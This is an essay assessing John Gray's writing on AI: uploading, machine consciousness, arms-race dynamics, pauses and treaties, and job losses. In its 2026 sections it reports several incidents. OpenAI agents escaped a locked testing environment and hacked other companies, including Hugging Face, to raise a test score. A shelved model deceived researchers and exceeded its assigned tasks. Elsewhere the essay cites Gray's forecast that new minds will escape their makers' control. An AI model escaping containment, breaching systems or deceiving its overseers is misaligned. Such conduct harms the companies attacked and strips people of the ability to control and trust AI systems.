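In California in the 1980s, Gray asked some advocates of cryonics how long it would take to develop the means of reviving a frozen body. They told him not much more than a century. He pointed out that the previous hundred years or so had included a civil war, two world wars and the Great Depression, and asked how the bodies would stay frozen through another such century. The storage companies would go bust, the power would fail, and the laws protecting the bodies could disappear. By his account, the advocates looked at him blankly. For them, he writes, "American society was already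 immortal". Uploaded minds would run the same risk, because somebody would have to maintain their computers.

How much this matters depends on how likely storage is to fail. The figures below are illustrative and are not Gray's. They assume that each storage site has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing everything in it. A person stored at two sites dies only if both fail in the same year, because either site can restore the other. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is 1 in 10,000 each year.

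| Arrangement | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 37% | 0.004% |
| Two independent sites | 99% | 90% |
| Two sites, plus a 0.1% yearly chance of a war that destroys both | 90% | 33% |

The second site helps greatly unless something can strike both at once. If the same war could reach every site, no number of extra sites would raise the last figure above about 37 per cent. Over a long enough period, any fixed yearly risk makes destruction almost certain. A mind would have a real chance of lasting for ever only if its yearly risk kept falling fast enough for the sum of all its future risks to be finite.

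Backups therefore extend life without making anyone immortal. Gray makes the same distinction in the Big Think interview: "indefinite longevity is not immortality". But someone who might accept extra years of health from de Grey has no obvious reason to refuse several centuries in a computer, provided that he would be the one living them. Gray does suggest that the company might be bad, and imagines the immortals stuck beside a digital Donald Trump at a never-ending Mar-a-Lago, but that is only a reason to care about who else is there.

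Gray's argument about institutions is stronger against cryonics. Nobody can keep a spare of a frozen body, so its odds of survival are those of a single site. Chalmers adds that much information may be lost in death, and that we do not know whether freezing preserves enough of what remains. But revival would raise fewer doubts about identity than uploading, because the same brain would start working again. Chalmers compares it to waking from a long coma. Some enthusiasts also consider catastrophe, unlike the Californians Gray describes. *Planning for preservation in the age of AI*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, discusses a future in which superintelligent AI kills everyone.

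### Matter that thinks

Gray has argued since at least 2015 that minds don't need flesh, though he also argues against uploading. *The Soul of the Marionette* discusses the materialism of Giacomo Leopardi, an early nineteenth-century Italian poet. Leopardi believed that everything is a kind of matter, including what we call the soul, so our thinking shows that matter thinks. In passages collected in Goodreads' *The Soul of the Marionette Quotes*, Gray describes both humans and beasts as "conscious machines". He adds that if consciousness comes in degrees, it may also exist in plants, jellyfish and worms.

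He applied this to robots in a May 2015 interview, VICE's *Through Flaws in the Machine, Robots May Develop “Souls”*. He said machines might begin without awareness and acquire it, along with the sensation of choice, through flaws that crept into them. He welcomed the idea because it meant that Silicon Valley would never get the perfected beings it wanted. Flavorwire's *Will Our Robot Overlords Be Freer Than Us?* quotes his reason for expecting flaws: the makers of the first thinking machines will themselves be "flawed, intermittently lucid animals". Faults in machines don't usually produce awareness, and he doesn't explain how these would.

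Gray's argument in his February 2017 New Statesman review of *Homo Deus* is better. Harari had claimed that intelligence was "decoupling from consciousness", since algorithms already traded shares and recommended books without being aware of anything. Gray pointed out that Harari also thinks humans are algorithms. Consciousness somehow appeared in us, presumably through natural selection, so Harari had no reason to assume that it could not appear in machines. This argument works well against Harari, but it has no force against someone who denies that humans are algorithms.

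In the 2023 essay, Gray dropped the reference to algorithms. If our minds evolved in the material world, he wrote, then matter can be self-aware, and a mind in a machine would be no more mysterious than one in a cat or a gorilla. By April 2026 he had become more confident. He quoted Leopardi again and added Baruch Spinoza, the seventeenth-century philosopher who held that mind and matter are the same thing. One objection is that machines lack qualia, the felt qualities of experience, because they lack living bodies with sense organs. Gray replied that the octopus surely has an inner life in a body very different from ours. He predicted that robots would acquire qualia from their metal bodies and sensors, and that it "cannot be long" before they do.

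### From possible to soon

Leopardi's argument shows that some matter can think, but not which matter or in what arrangement, so it doesn't show that a machine could. Spinoza doesn't help Gray as much as he supposes, because Spinoza thought that all things were animate to some degree. If so, a robot would not have to acquire a mind from its sensors, since the metal it is made from would already have the beginnings of one. Gray calls consciousness an "emergent" property of matter, which suggests that matter must first be organised in the right way, but he never says what way that is. Flavorwire complains that his belief in the limited consciousness of all matter is as metaphysical as the doctrines he attacks.

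The octopus is good evidence that consciousness does not require a human body, or even a backbone. But it is also a living animal with neurons, which fits Seth's observation that everything most people now agree is conscious is alive. Sensors alone cannot be enough for consciousness, since a burglar alarm has them and feels nothing.

Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that consciousness depends on our being living organisms. His prize-winning essay on the same theme starts with the idea that the brain constantly predicts the causes of the signals it receives. Because its most basic task is to keep the body alive, it must also predict and regulate internal conditions such as heart rate and blood oxygen. Seth thinks that emotions and moods are how this regulation feels from the inside, and that the regulation extends to the metabolism of each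 cell, where living matter continually rebuilds itself. A robot with cameras and touch sensors would perceive the world, but it would have no living body to maintain.

Gray writes that resistance to the idea of sentient machines "is not scientific in origin" and traces it to the religious belief that only humans have souls. Seth is a counterexample, because he counts human exceptionalism among the biases that lead people to see consciousness in chatbots. We prize language as uniquely human, so we are too impressed when a machine produces it.

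Seth admits that he has no conclusive argument and that he holds a minority view. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living things. *Diverse Intelligence*, another reply to Seth, is closer to Gray's point about the octopus. It cites unexpected abilities in very simple systems, and hybrids of evolved and engineered material, as reasons to doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness could be made of.

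None of this supports Gray's claim that it "cannot be long" before machines are conscious. Seth does not rule out artificial consciousness, but he considers it unlikely on AI's current path and more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. He and Gray therefore disagree less about whether a machine could ever be conscious than about how soon and what sort of machine it would be. Gray has some eminent support on timing, since Seth reports that Geoffrey Hinton believes conscious machines already exist. But Gray gives no rate of progress and names no missing component that engineers are about to supply, whereas Kurzweil, whose timetable he scorns, does explain his reasoning.

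It would also be hard to tell when the moment had come. Seth notes that there is no definitive test for consciousness, because researchers don't agree on what it requires. Some researchers draw up a list of indicators from several scientific theories and check an AI system against them. An indicator might be a central workspace that makes information available to the whole system, or a mechanism by which the system monitors its own states. The more indicators a system has, the more seriously they take the possibility that it is conscious. This is more informative than asking a chatbot how it feels, since the chatbot has learned from human writing how people answer. But the method usually assumes that the right computation would be enough for consciousness, which Seth disputes, so a high score should not persuade him that a system is conscious.

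Gray doubted in April 2017 that an upload would be conscious, two months after defending machine consciousness against Harari, so the defence was not a later change of mind. He could consistently say that machines may develop minds of their own while a file copied from a dead brain stays inert. But his 2026 argument makes this harder to maintain. If sensors and a metal body can give a robot qualia, they should be able to do the same for an upload installed in a robot, which is what Max More wants.

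Gray would then do better to base his case on identity and argue that the upload might well be someone, but not the person who died. Seth's objection is stronger. He argues that an upload on a digital computer would probably not be conscious, but Gray cannot use this argument without giving up his confidence in conscious robots.

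## What does Gray expect from AI instead of salvation?

Gray expects AI to transform human life without anyone in charge. In *Homo Deus*, Harari asks whether somebody might "hit the brakes" on technical change, and concludes that nobody knows where the brakes are. In his February 2017 New Statesman review, Gray replied that finding them would make little difference. He argued that humanity as a whole, the driver Harari had in mind, does not exist, and that if one group slowed down, its rivals would soon speed things up again.

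Gray was blunter in August 2023, a few months after an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause their work. "There is no chance of any pause," he wrote, because companies compete for business and states for power. He quoted I. J. Good, who had once thought that human survival depended on building a superintelligent machine. By 1998 Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced with "extinction", because international competition would prevent anyone from stopping. In April 2026 Gray repeated that there is no "we" that could halt the process, because if America or Europe banned a line of research, China and others would continue it.

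### Treaties without a "we"

Gray runs together two arguments, one about agency and one about incentives. He is right that humanity is not an agent, but that proves little. Britain isn't an agent in his sense either, since it also consists of many human animals with old enmities, yet it passes laws and collects taxes. His argument about incentives is much better. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the usual name for this difficulty, the prisoner's dilemma.

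Suppose, with invented numbers, that two laboratories each score 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. Each laboratory gains a point by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and score 2 when they could have scored 3. They can escape this without merging into a single agent. If a government fines any laboratory that races, both will slow down once the fine, multiplied by the chance of detection, exceeds one point.

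Governments did something similar, without a world government to force them, when they agreed the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and richer members later set up a fund to help poorer ones switch to substitutes. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the treaty, and use of the controlled chemicals has fallen by about 99 per cent. Some producers cheated, and in 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

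AI is harder to restrain than CFCs were. Countries lost little by giving up CFCs because chemical companies could sell substitutes, but a country that gives up a lead in AI may lose markets or wars. Anyone can detect CFCs by sampling the atmosphere, while AI training happens inside private buildings. Inspectors could look for the chips and the power supply, which are hard to hide, but these reveal little about what the software can do. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which did not provide for inspections, is a better precedent for Gray. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built an enormous germ-weapons programme. Gray is wrong to think that restraint needs a collective agent, but he has good reason to doubt that there will be much restraint.

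### The slowdown of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment. They had hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training.

A week later AI workers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing AI down, which by their own account do not exist. The text, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes every company and country as "under intense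 competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. That description fits Gray's view.

Two companies did shelve or delay a model. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short on safety, Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Gangwar (2026) adds in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI released a successor in November, so it gave up one product and perhaps a month or two. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Dario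 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American rivals are seldom more than a few months apart.

These decisions count against what Gray wrote in 2023, when he ruled out any pause. They count much less against his 2017 version, in which somebody slows down and somebody else speeds up, because each company acted alone and neither stopped competing.

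Governments have done less. Three American states have passed laws on the safety of the most advanced AI, a kind of binding action that Gray's argument leaves little room for. But the lawmakers behind them evidently don't think their own laws are enough, because in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) they urged the laboratories to coordinate on pace, which they called probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

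In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* adds that they planned further talks by November. The two rivals cooperated, but neither promised to limit anything. Four days after that agreement, six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House, which President Trump called "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes the accord as formalized self-regulation.

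The most ambitious plans are still only proposals. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out Andy Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. Members would accept that humans must keep control of AI, developers must report incidents, and independent experts must be able to check their work. Gray never denied that people would call for such a compact, so the call does not refute him. Amodei agrees with Gray that a complete halt is "infeasible", though he also thinks it undesirable.

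### Homer's gods

Gray expects many kinds of post-human being, not the single superintelligence that some people hope for and others fear. In the 2017 New Statesman review, he argued that post-human evolution will have no plan, just as human evolution had none. Governments and corporations will create new kinds of being for their own purposes, criminal cartels and cults will get hold of some of them, and before long some will escape their makers' control. There could be as many kinds as there are groups with the technology. He traces the belief in one supreme machine to monotheism, and recommends Homer as a better guide because Homer's gods are always at war with one another.

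A blog post at The New Atlantis notes that this closely follows C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, which warned of a few "Conditioners" who would remake everyone else. Gray also explores what would happen if the Conditioners disagreed, which Lewis did not do in that book.

By 2026 Gray was thinking mainly of war. He writes that if disaster comes, it will come from AI systems that serve hostile powers, perhaps in a nuclear exchange too fast for anyone to interrupt. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, averted a war by disbelieving a false alarm, but a faster system might leave no time for someone to do the same. Gray thinks such a war would kill billions of people but would be more likely to destroy the machines than the human species. Data centres need electricity and fresh water, while scattered survivors could scavenge.

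His premise about evolution doesn't establish this, because a process without a goal can still leave one type dominant. Several human species once shared the earth, and only one is left. Gray partly concedes this when he allows that one type of mind might prevail "at least for a while". Good's intelligence explosion could bring this about, because a machine that kept improving itself could turn a small lead into an enormous one.

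For now the leading companies are closely matched, which favours Gray. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it now helps to build its own successors. The faster everyone moves, the more a lead of a few months matters. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't fit Gray's picture of warring gods either. Amodei describes the agents behind it as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. They served no government and were trying to get a better score on a test.

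### Whose problem is it?

In his 2026 review, Gray also disagrees with the business plan that Hassabis wrote with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. According to Sebastian Mallaby's summary in the book under review, they argued that society's problems, from stabilising capitalism to feeding a growing population, had become too complex for human brains. Adding more people didn't help much, because large organisations are slow. Their solution was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to match people across most intellectual tasks.

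Gray objects that the plan assumes the problems are obvious. It presents the financial crisis of 2008 as a reason to stabilise capitalism, whereas socialists and environmentalists saw the crisis as a reason to replace capitalism. People also disagree about whether rising divorce rates show that the family is breaking down or that women have more power over their lives. A society that treated assisted dying as normal might be considered better, because people had more control and suffered less, or worse, because it devalued some lives. More intelligence would not end these disagreements, since the two sides may already have the same facts. Gray accepts that AGI could make the National Health Service run more smoothly, but denies that it could determine what a life is worth.

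This is a good argument, but it applies to fewer problems than Gray suggests. Disputes about assisted dying also turn on facts, such as how often relatives put pressure on the sick, and better evidence can change the minds of people who share a value. Many other problems involve no disagreement about goals. DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins, and hardly anyone objected to that goal. Conflicts of value are therefore a serious obstacle to the hope that AI will bring political harmony, but not to the hope that it will cure diseases.

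In April 2017 Gray made a similar complaint about effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to find how to do the most good. He called it little more than a "reheated version" of the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, who wanted to replace traditional moral reasoning with "moral arithmetic". His example was the money that Peter Thiel and Elon Musk had given for research on the risks of AI. He asked why it is more rational to reduce a hypothetical danger to the species than to make living people happier, for instance by helping them cope with disability.

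Nobody can answer that by arithmetic without first deciding how much future people count, which is not a question of arithmetic. Effective altruists could reply that they need not agree with Bentham about everything. Anyone who divides a fixed budget between causes is already comparing them, and may as well do it openly. Gray's example is also less convincing now, because by 2023 he had "little doubt that AI poses a threat to humankind", which suggests the research was worth funding.

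### Companions and copywriters

Gray thinks that people could survive AI and still lose much of what makes their lives human. In 2023 he described its logic as "the progressive displacement of actual experience by mechanical simulacra". People would exchange troublesome relationships for artificial friends and lovers, and the daily encounters of a common life for video surveillance. They would also lose chance events, such as a glance that begins a love affair. Many people would do little with their bodies, but they would still have them, whereas Kurzweil hopes that people will leave the body behind.

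In 2026 Gray added that chatbots already take the place of friends, partners and therapists for people who are short of time. He gives no figures, and he doesn't consider that someone might talk to a chatbot and also see friends, or might have had no friends to give up. His forecast requires only that people keep choosing whatever is easier, and it could come true without conscious machines or a war.

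Gray's prediction about work is more definite. He advised readers to think twice before becoming translators, copywriters, lecturers, solicitors or accountants, because AI would do to the "knowledge classes" what tractors did to farm labourers, and much faster. He warns of mass poverty followed by revolutionary politics. In 2023 he wrote that job losses could run into tens of millions worldwide over the coming decade, which is the closest he has come to giving a figure. In a world of eight billion people, losses on that scale would be painful but would not by themselves amount to mass poverty.

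### Neither collapse nor exit

Gray is gloomy about technology, but he does not hope for it to break down. Paul Kingsnorth, an English writer and former environmental activist, seems to hope for this in *Against the Machine*. In *The prophecies of Paul Kingsnorth*, Gray (2025) admires the book but dismisses the hope. His example of a breakdown is the Russian civil war, in which about ten million people died, eight million of them from famine and epidemics, and the Bolsheviks won through better organisation and "more methodical cruelty".

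He argues that a global collapse would be worse, because most of the world's eight billion people could not live without shipping, refrigeration and mechanised farming. When deliveries stopped, city dwellers would plunder the smallholdings, militias would fight over the land, and some tyrant would eventually rebuild industry. Opting out in advance is no safer. Tibet stood apart from the modern world until China invaded it in 1950. American warships arrived in Japan in 1853 to open it to trade, and Japan then industrialised so fast that it destroyed a Russian fleet in 1905. In 2023 Gray thought that some societies might opt out of AI, though he didn't say that they would fare well. He does not oppose technology itself. He says nuclear power, sea walls and sturdier cities could help people live with a warming climate if states were peaceful enough to use them well.

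This explains why Gray praises Hassabis, who declined to sign the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Gray sees "more dignity in being a player" than in a futile attempt to leave the table. Amodei also thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, but because the AI systems of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling powerful ones. He compares studying them to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn more from today's models, so he believes extra time to study them is now worthwhile, and that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

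Gray's choice between playing and leaving omits this possibility, which Hassabis seems to favour. Hassabis has proposed an international body to coordinate the last steps to AGI, and Axios reported in December 2026 that he had backed Amodei's September call for a slower pace. Gray's praise is also awkward because if Hassabis can make AI safer by how he builds it, people have some control over the process after all. Otherwise, he deserves little credit beyond his composure. A careful player may even make matters worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that when Anthropic races ahead to set a good example, it leads other companies to race too.

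### Is this fatalism?

*John Gray and the Puppets of Gloom*, a response to *The Soul of the Marionette* on the blog Utopia or Dystopia, accuses Gray of accepting the futurists' forecast. Like Kurzweil, Gray expects AI to supplant human beings, and he adds only that the machines will share our vices. The blogger thinks Gray should have treated the forecast as a political project, because people are carrying it out. In the blogger's view, presenting it as fate hides those people's role, and readers who follow Gray's advice to cultivate an inner freedom will do nothing to stop them.

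Karpf (2026) aims *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* at Amodei, whom he does not trust to set the pace. "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable," he writes. He argues that new technologies follow the money, and that regulation can make some uses profitable and others unprofitable.

Gray could answer that he has not hidden the people and institutions behind AI. In his 2017 review he names governments, corporations and cartels as the makers and users of new minds, and in his 2026 review he dwells on the rivalry between Thiel, Musk, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg. He could also say that taking politics seriously is what makes him doubt that anyone will stop. He also thinks that chance will be decisive, so the future he describes is not fixed, even though nobody controls it.

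Gray may be more pessimistic about people than about machines. In a review excerpted in e-flux's *Three visions of technological progress*, the critic Meghan O'Gieblyn finds that his view of human nature owes much to Augustine and Calvin, who thought it thoroughly corrupt. But the Montreal Protocol made good behaviour cheaper and bad behaviour easier to detect, without requiring anybody to become a better person.

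Gray's comparison with the climate also weakens his case. He wrote in 2023 that humankind can no more master AI than it can halt climate change. Even if it can't halt climate change, how far the planet warms still depends on how much carbon people burn, and a world two degrees warmer is very different from one four degrees warmer. Amodei says much the same about AI when he denies that building it is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice". He has a commercial interest in believing that careful companies can make AI safe, and he may well overestimate how safe. Gray could reply, as he argued in 2017, that rivals soon undo any slowdown. That is a strong objection to one company slowing down alone, but a weaker one to rules that also bind its rivals, which Amodei is asking for.
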